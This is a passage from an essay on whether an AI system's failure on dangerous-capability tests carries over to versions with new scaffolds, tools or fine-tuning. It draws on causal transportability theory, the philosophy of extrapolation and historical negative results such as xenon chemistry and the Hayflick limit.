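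If the modification may have altered every mechanism, the diagram needs an S node at every variable. Bareinboim and Pearl note that researchers then have to work out the effect in the target from scratch, which for a heavily fine-tuned model means testing that model itself.

### Conditions that never occurred in the test

A new tool may also create conditions that no tested attempt included. If the tested scaffold had no debugger, the evaluators have no success rate for attempts with one, and they cannot estimate it by reweighting the attempts they have.

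They can still calculate a range, because a success rate always lies between 0 and 100%. Suppose the new scaffold attaches a debugger in 40% of attempts, and the other 60% succeed at the same 24% rate as attempts with the search tool alone. Those 60% contribute 0.6 × 24% = 14.4%. The attempts with the debugger add between 0 and 40 percentage points, so the overall rate is between 14.4% and 54.4%. If the scaffold attaches the debugger in every attempt, the range is 0 to 100%, and the earlier test puts no limit on the modified system's success rate.

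Ameur and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for agents some of whose attempts are unlike those used to check the judge. In their numerical example, 20% of attempts are of this kind, and the agent's success rate must lie between 44.5% and 64.5%. The true rate is 52.5%. Extrapolating from short attempts gives 43.1%, which is below that range.

Epidemiologists face this problem when a trial excluded some of the people they want to treat. In *Transportability without positivity*, Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) say that researchers commonly respond by narrowing the target population or adjusting for fewer variables. They prefer to keep the original question and fill the gap with a simulation based on outside knowledge, which worked in their examples when they chose the simulation model carefully. Evaluators could restrict their conclusion to modifications without a debugger, or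 borrow an estimate of the debugger's value from other tests, such as the rerun of Meta's security tests with Naptime. If they borrow an estimate, they should tell readers that it is an assumption.

### Effects that bypass the graph

The formula can fail even if the model's weights stay the same and every value of Z occurred in the test, because the modification may affect success through a path missing from the causal diagram. Suppose the search tool still finds the manual page in 80% of attempts, but in half of all attempts it also finds a finished attack program, which the scaffold runs automatically. If that program always works, the system succeeds at least 50% of the time. The prediction of 24% was for a model that reads the page and works out the attack itself, which the model doesn't need to do when the search tool finds the program.

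Scaffolds written by AI systems already take work away from the model in this way. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had stronger models build scaffolds for weaker ones, and the successful scaffolds often handed parts of the task to ordinary program code. On BigToM, a test of reasoning about what other people believe, the best scaffolds turned much of the test into fixed rules. The weaker of two target models gained more from the scaffolds than the stronger one, the opposite of the pattern with Naptime. One possible explanation is that a scaffold that needs little from the model can help a weak model as much as a strong one, but the weaker model may also have had more room to improve.

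An unnoticed path can also lower the success rate. For example, the search tool may return long, irrelevant pages that use up the token budget or distract the model, so that the modified system does worse than the formula predicts.

In the diagram, a bypass and the effect of fine-tuning both appear as an arrow from S to Y that does not pass through Z. But evaluators can often fix the diagram for a frozen model. If they notice that some search results contain attack programs, they can add this to Z as another variable and test the model with such programs available.

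Evaluators should look mainly for variables that affect success. In simulations by Mehrotra and colleagues, estimates were most accurate when they adjusted for every cause of the outcome, and less accurate when they also adjusted for variables that differed between the populations but did not affect the outcome. Their medical example shows that estimating a difference between two groups can require adjusting for fewer variables than estimating an absolute risk. Researchers had to adjust only for blood pressure to predict how much a program reduces the risk of cognitive decline, but to predict the risk itself they also needed to know who carried a certain gene. Judgments about dangerous abilities usually depend on the absolute success rate, so they require adjusting for the larger set of variables.

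### When a zero carries over

The formula also shows when evaluators may apply a negative finding to modified systems without knowing much about them. The weights P*(z) add up to one, so the overall success rate is an average of the rates in the separate conditions and cannot exceed the highest of them:

P*(y | do(x)) ≤ max P(y | do(x), z), taken over all values of z

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the modification. If a modification changes only how often the conditions occur, the modified system cannot do better than the tested system did in its best condition. In the search example, that limit is 30%, which a perfect search tool would reach.

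A zero therefore carries over if the evaluators tested every condition that affects success and could occur after the modification, if the results gave a low upper limit in each condition separately, and if the modification changes only how often the conditions occur. The evaluators then don't need to forecast which tools people will build. They have the premise that was missing from the inference from p(m0), at least for this part of M(B).

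The number of attempts in each condition matters more than the total. For an upper limit of 5%, the evaluators need the same 59 straight failures as before in every condition. Testing more conditions doesn't raise the number needed in each, because the evaluators would reach a false conclusion only if every attempt failed in a condition whose true success rate was above 5%. That happens at most 5% of the time, however many other conditions they test. The 50 attempts with random pages fell well short of this standard because only about five of them had the page that mattered.

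The total still grows quickly, since four features that may each be present or absent make 16 conditions, which require 944 attempts for a 5% limit. Evaluators can avoid most of these attempts if they assume that an extra tool or piece of information never makes the model worse. They then need only 59 attempts, all in the most favorable condition, where the model has the manual page, the debugger and every other aid. Pearl and Bareinboim note that such assumptions can justify conclusions that the diagram alone does not. But METR found that some scaffolds with more features did worse than its simple one, so it would be prudent to test a few combinations with fewer aids too.

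The resulting limit applies to single attempts, not repeated ones, and only under the conditions the evaluators listed. If someone invents a kind of tool that nobody had considered, the limit no longer applies, because the tool creates a condition outside the test.

### The objection that nobody knows the right graph

A language model has billions of weights, and the software around it changes from month to month, so evaluators cannot be confident that their causal graph includes every arrow. Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2025) make the same complaint from medicine. In *Transportability without Graphs*, they write that the knowledge of the causal graph these methods require "rarely holds in practice". Their method searches for a suitable set Z without a graph, by checking whether outcomes in the target match the experiment's results at the same values of Z. If it finds no suitable set,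 it gives no estimate. But the method needs data on outcomes in the target, which for AI would mean results from the modified system on the task itself. Evaluators who have those results hardly need the inference, and philosophers raise the same objection to extrapolation in general.

Pearl and Bareinboim accept that their method requires a lot of background knowledge, but argue that drawing the diagram makes the assumptions visible, so other people can dispute them. They say researchers like to warn of threats to a conclusion but avoid stating what would justify it, and so "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) also notes that without a diagram it can be hard to tell whether a result carries over.

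The reply is stronger than it may look, because people who draw no diagram still implicitly assume one. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that anyone who reads a test score as a measure of ability presupposes a theory of that ability. Likewise, someone who concludes from 50 failures that modified versions would fail has assumed that no modification affects anything important to success. That assumption corresponds to a diagram with no S nodes, and as Mehrotra and colleagues point out, leaving out an arrow or an S node is a stronger assumption than including it. A cautious evaluator would start with S nodes everywhere and remove each one only for a stated reason.

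For the search tool, the reason might be that the weights, the command limit and the server are unchanged, and that the tool returns only pages from the manual. A critic can check each claim. If the critic finds that the tool also searches the internet, for example, the evaluators have to put the S node back.

An assumption can be stated openly and still be false, and a precise figure such as 24% may make a doubtful diagram look more trustworthy than it is. Evaluators can guard against this by comparing some predictions with actual results. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) estimates how automatic scores relate to real quality on one system, then checks whether the same relation holds on changed systems. It held for a copy of the system, a premium model and a version with a different prompt, but clearly failed for a system made deliberately unhelpful.

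Evaluators could do the same with a few modified systems that are cheap to build. If the formula predicts a 24% chance of breaking in with the search tool, but the system breaks in 15 times out of 20, something is missing from the diagram. If the predictions hold for several different tools, evaluators have some reason to trust them for another tool of the same kind. Checks on a frozen model would not justify the same confidence after fine-tuning, because the success rates in the formula may no longer be right.

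## What philosophers require of an extrapolation

Evaluators can use the transport formula only if they can draw a causal graph of both systems, and if they know that much about the modified system, they may not need the original test. Philosophers of science know this problem from research that uses animals to learn about humans.

### The extrapolator's circle

Toxicologists test substances on rats because they can't test them on people. They then *extrapolate*, inferring from the rats what a substance would do to people, although the two species differ in ways that may affect the result. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined this inference in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of the book, explains that extrapolation is worthwhile only when researchers can't study the target directly. But to justify it, they have to know that rats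 and people are alike in the respects that matter, and this seems to require the knowledge about people that they lack. Steel calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle*.

Evaluators face the same circle with a modified AI system. If they have not tested it, they need some other reason to think it would fail too.

One response is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise, which Steel calls *simple induction*. Trott points out that this makes extrapolation easier to justify the less one knows, because people who know little about two populations know of few differences between them. Evaluators who never read the records of the failed attempts would have a stronger case for extrapolating than colleagues who read them and noticed a missing tool. Simple induction also doesn't explain why similarity should be the default, or what to infer once someone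 finds a difference.

The assumption fails by its own standard for modified AI systems. People usually modify a system to make it succeed, so they choose changes they expect to matter. The modified system therefore always differs from the tested one in at least one known way that somebody had a reason to think relevant.

### Aflatoxin in rats, mice and people

Steel's own answer is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers work out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the population they can study, then compare that population with the one they want to draw conclusions about at the steps where the two are most likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mold that grows on food.

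Experiments showed that aflatoxin causes cancer in rats but found no such effect in mice. People exposed to aflatoxin had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also carried the hepatitis B virus, which causes liver cancer too (Khosrowi 2019, *Extrapolation of causal effects*). Researchers could not ethically run the experiment that would have settled the matter, so they needed to know whether people are more like rats or mice.

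Researchers compared how rats, mice and people process the poison, which happens in two phases. The first phase was similar in all three species, though faster in mice. The second phase made the poison harmless very effectively in mice, but not in rats or people. In the liver cells of living rats, a product of the poison also bound to DNA, and a particular mutation became unusually common. The same mutation appeared in laboratory cultures of other cells, including human ones. The researchers concluded that rats were a better guide to the poison's effect on people than mice were.

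More poison was bound to DNA in people than in rats, so the effect in rats may be a lower limit for the effect in people. Trott reasonably cautions that if the human figures come from cell cultures and the rat figures from living animals, researchers should also test cultured rat cells.

The mouse experiments gave a negative result, which simple induction would have extended to people. Comparing the steps shows that this would have been a mistake, because the step that protects mice from the cancer works much less well in people. The researchers learned this without tracing the whole process in people, which is how Steel hopes to escape the circle.

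He also offers a shortcut for cases where every influence of the poison has to pass through one late step. Researchers can then compare the species at that step alone, because any important earlier difference will show up there. Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, list the two conditions for this: no path may bypass the late step, and the earlier steps must leave a distinctive mark on it. They think researchers often know too little to confirm either condition.

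### A software repair that fails partway

Evaluators can trace a failed AI task in the same way. They list the steps, find the one where the system fails, and ask whether any modification within the budget could change that step. They don't have to understand the model's weights. *What is mechanistic evidence and why do we need it for policy* (Marchionni and Reijula, 2019) argues that extrapolation requires evidence about the factors that connect a cause to its outcome, which can be found at any level and by any method.

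Suppose a large program stores dates in an outdated format, and fixing it requires consistent changes to 60 files. A system fails in all 40 attempts, and the evaluators read the records.

| Step | Attempts that completed it, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Reproduce the error | 38 |
| Find the code that causes it | 35 |
| Correct the first ten files | 31 |
| Correct the other 50 files in the same way | 0 |
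| Pass all of the program's tests | 0 |

After about ten files, the model starts to use a different name for the new date function, and later it undoes changes it had already made. It has lost track of its earlier work, which could happen for at least two reasons. The scaffold may delete the oldest text when the input becomes too long, including the model's earlier decisions. Or the decisions may still be in the input, but the model doesn't use them. The table would look the same in both cases. Russo (2009) raises a similar problem for Steel in *Comparative process tracing*, noting that different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities. Here the evaluators can check whether the old decisions were still in the inputs.

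If the scaffold had deleted them, a new scaffold that keeps notes might be enough. To find out, the evaluators can start the system at the eleventh file, with the first ten corrected and a short list of the decisions so far. If 14 of 20 such attempts finish the repair, the failure doesn't carry over, since a programmer could write a note-keeping scaffold in an afternoon. But the evaluators would still not know whether the model can write notes as good as theirs.

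If all 20 attempts fail, the evaluators have some evidence that notes alone would not help. But somebody could still split the job and give each file to a fresh copy of the model with the same page of instructions. No copy would have to remember anything, so this modification bypasses the failing step instead of repairing it.

To carry the failure over to all of M(B), the evaluators need an obstacle that no modification within the budget can remove or avoid. Suppose the program controls an old industrial machine, and the correct repair depends on how the machine responds to an undocumented command. The only such machine is in a locked factory that nobody with budget B can enter, and there are too many possible responses to guess. Notes, fresh copies, more tokens and fine-tuning don't help, because none of them supplies the missing response. The failure therefore carries over even to modifications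 the evaluators haven't thought of. It stops carrying over if somebody finds an old record of the machine's responses, or a way to repair the program without using the command.

A failure is in one respect easier to extrapolate than a success, because it carries over if even one necessary step is still impossible in the new system, whereas a success requires every necessary step to still work. However, the evaluators have to show that the step is necessary and that it stays impossible under every permitted modification.

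Pérez-González and Iranzo argue that evidence about mechanisms is much better at blocking an extrapolation than at supporting one. One relevant difference is enough to block it. To support it, the populations must be similar in most of the steps where they might differ, and even then something unnoticed may change the outcome. For example, soldiers on fixed rations lose weight if they exercise more, but people who choose their own meals may get hungrier and eat more. In a later paper, *Evidence of mechanisms in evidence-based policy*, Pérez-González is more favorable and argues that such evidence could play a crucial role in extrapolating a policy's effects.

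An extrapolation that fails for this reason is unjustified, but its conclusion may still be true. If evaluators know only that a modification changes the failing step, they should withdraw the claim that modified systems would fail, but they should not claim that those systems would succeed. The 14 finished repairs would justify more than withdrawing the claim, because they are direct evidence of success.

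### Predicting the effect of a change nobody has made

The aflatoxin researchers had an advantage evaluators often lack. People had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer, so the question was whether the poison had contributed. Khosrowi calls this kind of inference *attributive* extrapolation. In *predictive* extrapolation, neither the cause nor its effect has yet occurred in the target, and he argues that comparative process tracing is much harder to use there.

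His example is a program that reduced malaria in one region by giving out free insecticide-treated bed nets. The program works only if people hang the nets over their beds, but in some places people have used them for fishing. If nobody has given out nets in a second region, statistics from that region can't show what people there would do with them. Similarly, if a system never had a notes file, the records of its attempts can't show whether the model would consult one.

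Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process separately. Researchers could try the insecticide on mosquitoes from the second region and ask the people who live there how they would use the nets, though he warns that such answers can be unreliable. The 20 attempts that began at the eleventh file also tested a part separately, since they covered one step without the complete new scaffold.

He is also skeptical of methods like the transport formula, which adjust for how common certain conditions are in the target. As with fine-tuning, a condition may also have a different effect in the target, or even the opposite effect. Extra lessons may help students in one school but lower test scores in another, where the students who need them are stigmatized. Researchers would miss this if they only counted the students who take extra lessons in the second school. To rule out such differences, they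 may have to learn so much about the second school that they could predict the effect without studying the first.

In *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* (Khosrowi, 2021), he makes the circle a matter of degree. Evidence about the target may make the original result almost irrelevant without replacing it entirely. He proposes four conditions for a successful extrapolation:

- It answers the question that people are asking.
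- The evidence for its conclusion is strong enough, given what is at stake.
- The conclusion is accurate enough, which people can check only afterward.
- The original result still makes a real difference to the conclusion.

If 14 of 20 attempts succeed with a list of decisions, the 40 original failures hardly affect the conclusion, and by the last condition the evaluators are barely extrapolating. This is not a problem for a safety decision, because the evaluators want the right answer about the modified system, and the original test still helped by showing which step to examine. Reiss (2019) goes further in *Against external validity*, arguing that asking whether a result generalizes encourages poor reasoning and that researchers should reason about the target system itself. This is good advice for any modification that evaluators can build or test in part, but it is less helpful for software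 that nobody has written.

### Extrapolating without tracing the steps

Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, calls process tracing the best analysis of extrapolation so far, but suggests that some extrapolations may not need it. Russo mentions drug trials as a possible example. Researchers apply the results to a larger population, often without any account of how the drug works.

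The corresponding method for AI would be to use a track record. Suppose researchers had collected 200 cases in which a competent team failed at a task with one scaffold, and low-effort modifications later succeeded in 30 of them. For a similar new failure, evaluators could start from a 15% chance that a low-effort modification would succeed, even without knowing why the system failed. The collection would have to include modifications that didn't work, which people may not report. The 15% figure would also be weak evidence about a new kind of modification.

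Steel and Guala both discuss another success, the US government's auctions of broadcasting licenses. Economists tested several auction designs in laboratory experiments in 1993 and 1994, and the design the government chose later produced the expected results. The government could build the real auction to match the tested design. A company that keeps a model on its own servers has some of the same power, because it can limit customers' tools and token budgets.

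### Changes that alter the structure they act on

Steel also discusses *structure-altering* interventions, which change the causal relationships people used to predict their effects. A government irrigation project in a Malaysian village made it possible to grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first both rich and poor villagers benefited. But farmers now had to harvest the first crop quickly to plant the second, and landowners found that renting harvesting machines was better than hiring their neighbors, so poor villagers lost wages. The landowners also had less reason to offer the feasts, bonuses and lenient leases that had secured them reliable workers. Someone who understood the old village perfectly could still have made the wrong prediction, because the project changed how the village worked.

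Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique. A model of the economy may make good short-term forecasts and still fail to predict the effects of a new policy, because the policy changes how people make decisions.

A list of steps for an AI task can go out of date in the same way. Suppose the company with the outdated date format finds that AI systems are good at small repairs, so it reorganizes its program to pass all dates through a single file. The repair that once required consistent changes to 60 files now requires one change. The model is no better at keeping track of its work, but the step at which it failed no longer exists. Evaluators who considered only changes to the model and its scaffold would have missed this, so they also need to ask how people might rearrange the work to suit the system.

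### One known target or an open-ended set

The aflatoxin researchers had a single target that already existed. They could grow human cells in a dish, and human livers did not change in response to what the researchers published. Pérez-González and Iranzo point out that some targets do not exist yet, which makes it even harder to find all the steps at which they might differ from the system studied. Many of the systems in M(B) do not exist yet.

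The number of systems is a problem in itself. Suppose that evaluators consider 20 kinds of modification and conclude, for each one, that it would not help. If each conclusion has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The errors are probably not independent, since the same misunderstanding could affect several conclusions, and that would lower the chance. But people do not choose modifications at random. If they read that a model fails because it loses track of its work, they will try to fix that. They need only one modification that succeeds, and a good explanation of the failure helps them find it.

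Evaluators don't have to judge each modification separately if they find a limit that applies to all of them, like the missing fact about the factory machine. Such limits usually concern resources the modifier lacks, such as information, equipment or computing power. By contrast, "the model loses track after ten files" describes one system and is no reason to expect the same of modified versions.

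### Emeralds and failed repairs

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) approaches the problem through a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green, which suggests that all emeralds are green. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is examined before some future date and is green, or if it is first examined after that date and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue, but if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after the date will be blue. The observations fit both hypotheses equally well, so something else has to show which one we may extend to new cases.

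The 40 failed repairs also fit several hypotheses. Perhaps the model can't make long repairs, or can't make them without notes, or can't make them with a scaffold that deletes old text. All three hypotheses predict the 40 failures, but they make different predictions about the modified systems. A thousand more failures with the same scaffold would fit all three just as well. Evaluators can distinguish between them only by changing the suspected conditions or by using background knowledge about why the model fails.

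Goodman's own solution was to prefer words like "green", which people have used successfully in many past predictions. Reynolds doesn't rely on any single criterion, and asks only that people state what they are extending, to which cases, and on what evidence.

### Two sound studies that do not make a sound chain

The full inference from a failed test has at least two links. The system failed the benchmark, so it can't do the task. It can't do the task, so it couldn't do it after modification either. Reynolds's main point is that each link in such a chain may have good evidence while the chain as a whole does not. If W(C) means that the evidence is sufficient for inference C, then

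W(C1) and W(C2) do not imply W(C1 followed by C2)

Reynolds illustrates this with legal research. Suppose one study finds that a model answers 90% of questions correctly when it receives the relevant legal texts, and another finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in the memos of a product that finds its own texts. These results don't show that memos checked by lawyers are reliable, because neither study measured omissions. If the product overlooks a decisive case in 20% of requests, and the lawyers check only the citations that appear in the memos, a fifth of the memos are still defective.

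To find such gaps, Reynolds compares the two ends of each link in five respects. For the date repair, they might look like this.

| | The failed benchmark | The conclusion about modified systems |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One model in one scaffold | Every system in M(B) |
| Population of tasks | One program with 60 files to correct | Long repairs in any program |
| Conditions | No notes, fixed token limit | Any tools and limits the budget allows |
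| Outcome | All automatic tests pass | A repair that somebody can use |
| Period | The week of the test | As long as anyone has the model |

Each row that doesn't match requires its own evidence. For example, the outcomes differ because a repair that fails one minor test may still be good enough to use.

A chain can also break when all five respects match. Suppose researchers took 100 cases in which several older models had failed a long repair without notes, and reran them using a scaffold with notes. Only five succeeded. Evaluators might combine this with the new model's 40 failures and conclude that it would have succeeded with notes in about 5% of them.

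But in 90 of the 100 cases, the older models had never found the faulty code, and the notes fixed none of these failures. In the other ten, the models had found the code and then lost track of their work, and the notes fixed five. Most of the new model's failures are of the second kind, so 50% is a better starting point for those than 5%, though with only ten cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The 5% average was correct for the older models, but it left out the step at which they failed, and the chain depends on that step. Reynolds asks evaluators to keep results for individual items because a report that gives only the total omits this information.

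In a worked example about a law firm, Reynolds labels each claim as supported, defeated or unresolved. The claim that the product will still be reliable after an update remains unresolved, because nobody has tested the updated version. The claim that a modified system would fail is also unresolved if the evaluators have neither tested the modification nor found a limit that applies to it. A developer may still decide to release the model, but should not cite the failed benchmark as evidence about that modification.

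Some of the earlier work remains useful after an update, so Reynolds recommends reopening only the links that the update affects. For example, if somebody adds notes to the repair scaffold, the evaluators can keep the program, its tests and the scoring rules, but they have to run the system again.

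## Negative results that engineered conditions overturned, and some that survived

AI evaluators have had only a few years to learn which negative findings still hold after someone modifies the system. Chemists, biologists and physicists have much longer records of negative claims. Some of those claims turned out to be wrong when someone deliberately changed the conditions, and others have held under every change anyone has tried.

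### Xenon and fluorine

Xenon is one of the noble gases, which chemists long believed could not form compounds. Soon after argon, another noble gas, was discovered in the 1890s, chemists began trying to make it react, but they failed. Theories of chemical bonding later seemed to explain why. Atoms react by gaining, losing or sharing outer electrons, and the noble gases already have an especially stable arrangement of them. According to the American Chemical Society's *Neil Bartlett and the Reactive Noble Gases*, textbooks around the world taught that these gases were inert.

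The best documented test took place at the California Institute of Technology. The chemist Linus Pauling expected xenon to combine with fluorine, which is extremely reactive, and borrowed some xenon for his colleague Donald Yost. Yost and his student Albert Kaye passed a 30,000-volt discharge through a mixture of the two gases in a quartz apparatus and repeatedly cooled the contents to condense any product, but saw no change (Labinger, 2015, *Why Isn't Noble Gas Chemistry 30 Years Older?*). Their 1933 paper reported no definite evidence of a compound but added that a xenon fluoride might still exist.

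In 1962 Neil Bartlett, at the University of British Columbia, tried a different reagent. He had found that platinum hexafluoride could take electrons from oxygen. Removing an electron from xenon requires about as much energy, so he expected the reagent to work on xenon too. His reasoning resembles comparative process tracing, since he compared the two gases at the step that mattered. On March 23 he let the gases mix at room temperature, and an orange-yellow solid formed immediately. Other chemists repeated the experiment within months and soon made more compounds of xenon, and later of krypton and radon.

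Chemists had assumed that no reagent would work because the ones they had tried had failed. But even the reagent Yost and Kaye had used could work. Later in 1962, Rudolf Hoppe and his coworkers used it to make a xenon fluoride by almost the same method, and in 1965 Streng and Streng reported making the same compound with sunlight.

| | Yost and Kaye, 1933 | Hoppe and coworkers, 1962 | Streng and Streng, 1965 |
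|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel | Quartz | Quartz | Pyrex glass |
| Source of energy | Electric discharge | Electric discharge | Sunlight |
| Xenon pressure (mm of mercury) | 30 | About 250 | 350 |
| Fluorine pressure (mm of mercury) | 600 | About 500 | 374 |
| Time | Not stated | Up to 10 hours | Product on the second day |
| Result | No definite evidence of a compound | Xenon difluoride | Xenon difluoride |

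Labinger concludes that the gas mixture was the only apparent difference that could explain why Hoppe succeeded and Yost and Kaye did not. In a simplified model of the reaction, the product forms at a rate proportional to the xenon pressure, so Yost and Kaye's would have formed eight to ten times more slowly than Hoppe's, and probably even more slowly than that. They would have had to run the discharge for at least a day to see much product. They may well have made traces of the compound without recognizing it. A positive control would have exposed the problem, but they couldn't run one, because nobody had ever made a xenon compound.

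Their cautious statement is still true, but the general claim about noble gases held only for the lightest ones, and only for a while. Helium and neon had no known compounds in 2006, when the American Chemical Society honored Bartlett's work. In 2017 researchers reported a compound of helium and sodium, which they made at more than a million times atmospheric pressure.

### Human cells that stop dividing

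For the first half of the twentieth century, biologists believed that cells in a laboratory dish could divide forever if they had the right nutrients and surroundings. When a culture died, they blamed their own technique. Hayflick and Moorhead (1961), in *The serial cultivation of human diploid cell strains*, described 25 strains of normal cells from human fetuses, all of which could grow for only a limited time. They claimed that normal human cells cannot divide indefinitely. Hayflick (1965), in *The limited in vitro lifetime of human diploid cell strains*, put the limit at about 40 to 60 doublings.

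*A Brief History of the Mortality and Immortality of Cultured Cells* (Hayflick, 1998) describes how Hayflick and Moorhead tested the objection that poor conditions had killed their cells. They mixed male cells that had doubled 40 times with an equal number of female cells that had doubled 20 times. After 20 more doublings, only female cells were left. A virus or a missing nutrient should have harmed both kinds, since they shared a dish. Hayflick and Moorhead also sent young cultures to several leading specialists who doubted the result. If better technique could keep the cells alive, these specialists should have managed it, but their cultures stopped growing when the two had predicted.

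Biologists later traced the limit to *telomeres*, the repeated stretches of DNA at the ends of chromosomes. In these cells, telomeres lose about 50 base pairs, or units of DNA, at each doubling. Cancer cells can divide indefinitely, and most of them make telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. In 1998 researchers inserted the gene for the active part of telomerase into two types of normal human cells. When the researchers published, the modified cells had passed their usual limit by at least 20 doublings and were still dividing. Twenty doublings multiply the number of cells by about a million, which is more than enough to refute the limit for modified cells but doesn't show that they would divide forever.

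Hayflick and Moorhead's finding survived this, because they had claimed a limit on division only for normal cells and already knew that cancer cells had none. The further assumption that the limit would remain after somebody changed the cells' genes was wrong. Cancer cells had given good reason to doubt it, because they showed that no general principle prevents a human cell from dividing indefinitely. Once biologists knew the mechanism, they also knew which gene to insert.

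Poor conditions did matter for other types of cell. Some researchers reported that skin and breast cells stopped dividing even with telomerase, and concluded that these cells had a second limit. *Putative telomere-independent mechanisms of replicative aging reflect inadequate growth conditions* found that these cells did not stop early when grown on a layer of supporting cells. Hayflick and Moorhead had ruled out poor conditions only for their own cells, so the check had to be repeated for each new type.

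The old belief that cells are immortal relied partly on one famous success. Starting early in the twentieth century, the French surgeon Alexis Carrel and his colleague Albert Ebeling kept a culture of chicken heart cells growing for 34 years. Nobody has repeated this, even for two or three years. Hayflick suspects that the nutrient extract, which they made daily from chick embryos, added fresh living cells at each feeding. If he is right, the culture was not a genuine success and does not outweigh the failures to keep cells growing indefinitely.

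Belief in Carrel's result also made the negative finding very hard to publish. The editor who rejected Hayflick and Moorhead's paper in 1960 replied that any cells able to multiply would do so forever given the right "milieu in vitro" (conditions in the dish). On that view, every failure is the experimenter's fault, so no experiment could reveal a limit. Blaming every failure of an AI model on poor elicitation is the same mistake.

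### The Castle Bravo test

Lists of overturned negative results often include the US nuclear test Castle Bravo, conducted on March 1, 1954. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* (2020) gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. The fallout irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In the usual account, the designers had wrongly treated lithium-7, the more common form of lithium, as practically inert. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also attributes the miscalculation to the lithium fuel.

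Even if this account were correct, the case would differ from the xenon case, because the designers would have been relying on an assumption. Nobody had tested lithium-7 under comparable conditions and seen it fail to react.

But the account is probably wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, recalculated the test with modern software at Los Alamos, which had designed the device. They found that lithium-7 had not contributed very significantly to the yield. Colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, got similar results with their own software. Physicists in 1954 did understand lithium-7 poorly, which made the story plausible, but this was not the main reason for the error. Bates and Chadwick suspect other flaws in the calculations and write that the real reason may never be fully understood.

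The overall forecast therefore failed, but the assumption people usually blame was roughly right for this device. Before basing an argument on a famous surprise, people should check that they know what caused it.

### Apes, words and sentences

In the mid-twentieth century, psychologists raised a chimpanzee named Viki in a human home and tried to teach her to speak. After six years, according to *Language Instruction in the Laboratory*, she could say at most four recognizable words: "mama", "papa", "cup" and perhaps "up". But she recognized about 35 to 40 spoken words, so at least part of her difficulty was in producing words, and her failure to say more did not show that chimpanzees cannot learn them.

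From 1966, Allen and Beatrice Gardner taught a young chimpanzee, Washoe, signs from American Sign Language instead of spoken words. She learned about 130 signs in a little over four years, which contradicted the assumption that an animal that cannot say words cannot learn them. The rerun with Naptime showed that Meta's original security tests relied on a similarly faulty assumption.

Viki's failure to speak still holds as a result about speech, but its cause is unsettled. Many researchers blamed the shape of the vocal tract, and some thought apes lack the brain circuits for learning words. In *Chimpanzee utterances refute purported missing links for novel vocalizations and syllabic speech*, Ekström, Gannon and colleagues (2024) use old footage of two chimpanzees saying "mama" to dispute the claim about brain circuits.

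Washoe's success raised the question of whether apes could also form sentences. *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (Terrace, Petitto and colleagues, 1979) describes another chimpanzee, Nim, who was taught signs from the age of two weeks. He learned 125 signs, and over about a year and a half his teachers recorded 19,203 combinations of two or more signs. Some looked grammatical. In two-sign combinations, for example, he put "more" first 974 times and second 124 times. A statistical test showed that a habit of putting certain signs first or last could not explain such patterns.

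But the average length of Nim's combinations did not grow between the ages of 26 and 45 months, whereas it grows in children, including deaf children who sign. His longer combinations mostly repeated signs without adding information, and the longest, of 16 signs, used only five different signs to ask for an orange. Terrace and colleagues then studied videotapes and found that Nim's teachers had prompted most of his signing with their own previous signs. Terrace told Columbia Magazine that the team had been so busy watching the chimpanzee that "we weren't paying attention to the teacher". Films of Washoe and of a gorilla named Koko showed similar prompting.

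Terrace and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence that an ape could use a grammar. This part of the older negative claim survived the change from speech to signs. The evidence comes from a few animals and one general way of teaching, so it doesn't show that no training could teach an ape grammar.

Leroux, Schel and colleagues later reported, in *Call combinations and compositional processing in wild chimpanzees* (2023), that chimpanzees combine a call of surprise with a call for recruiting others in a way that resembles syntax. This is evidence against the broad claim that apes cannot combine signals into larger meaningful units, but it doesn't address whether Nim could learn to do so in a human language, which is what his teachers had asked.

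### Changing one element into another

For centuries, alchemists tried and failed to turn cheaper metals into gold by heating them, dissolving them in acids and mixing them with other substances. Their failures alone would show only that the recipes they tried didn't work, and one might suspect that somebody would eventually find one that did, as with xenon.

There is now a much stronger reason to expect failure. The number of protons in an atom's nucleus determines which element it is. Mercury has 80 and gold has 79, so turning mercury into gold requires changing the nucleus. Chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around the nucleus, typically with a few electron volts of energy per atom, while the energies that hold a nucleus together are about a million times greater. A new acid or a hotter furnace doesn't help, because it still acts on the electrons.

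Physicists turned one element into another by acting on the nucleus. In 1919 Ernest Rutherford reported bombarding nitrogen with fast particles from a radioactive source, and physicists later established that the collisions had turned some of it into oxygen. In 1941 others made radioactive gold by bombarding mercury with neutrons. These results refuted the claim that nobody can turn one element into another, but not the claim that no chemical process can do so.

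The claim that chemical processes leave elements unchanged can be tested because chemists can recognize a chemical process beforehand from the equipment, energies and particles involved. If they called a process chemical only when it left the elements unchanged, the claim would be true by definition and would predict nothing. An AI company that says "no amount of elicitation will bring out this ability" similarly needs a way to distinguish elicitation from the creation of a new ability before seeing the result. If it reclassifies every successful fine-tuning run as the creation of a new ability, no result can disprove its claim, and the claim doesn't protect anyone.

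Even a good boundary can have odd cases near it. Radioactive beryllium-7 turns into lithium through a nuclear change, in which the nucleus captures one of the atom's electrons, but the rate can vary by about 1% depending on which chemical compound the beryllium is in.

### Machines that run forever

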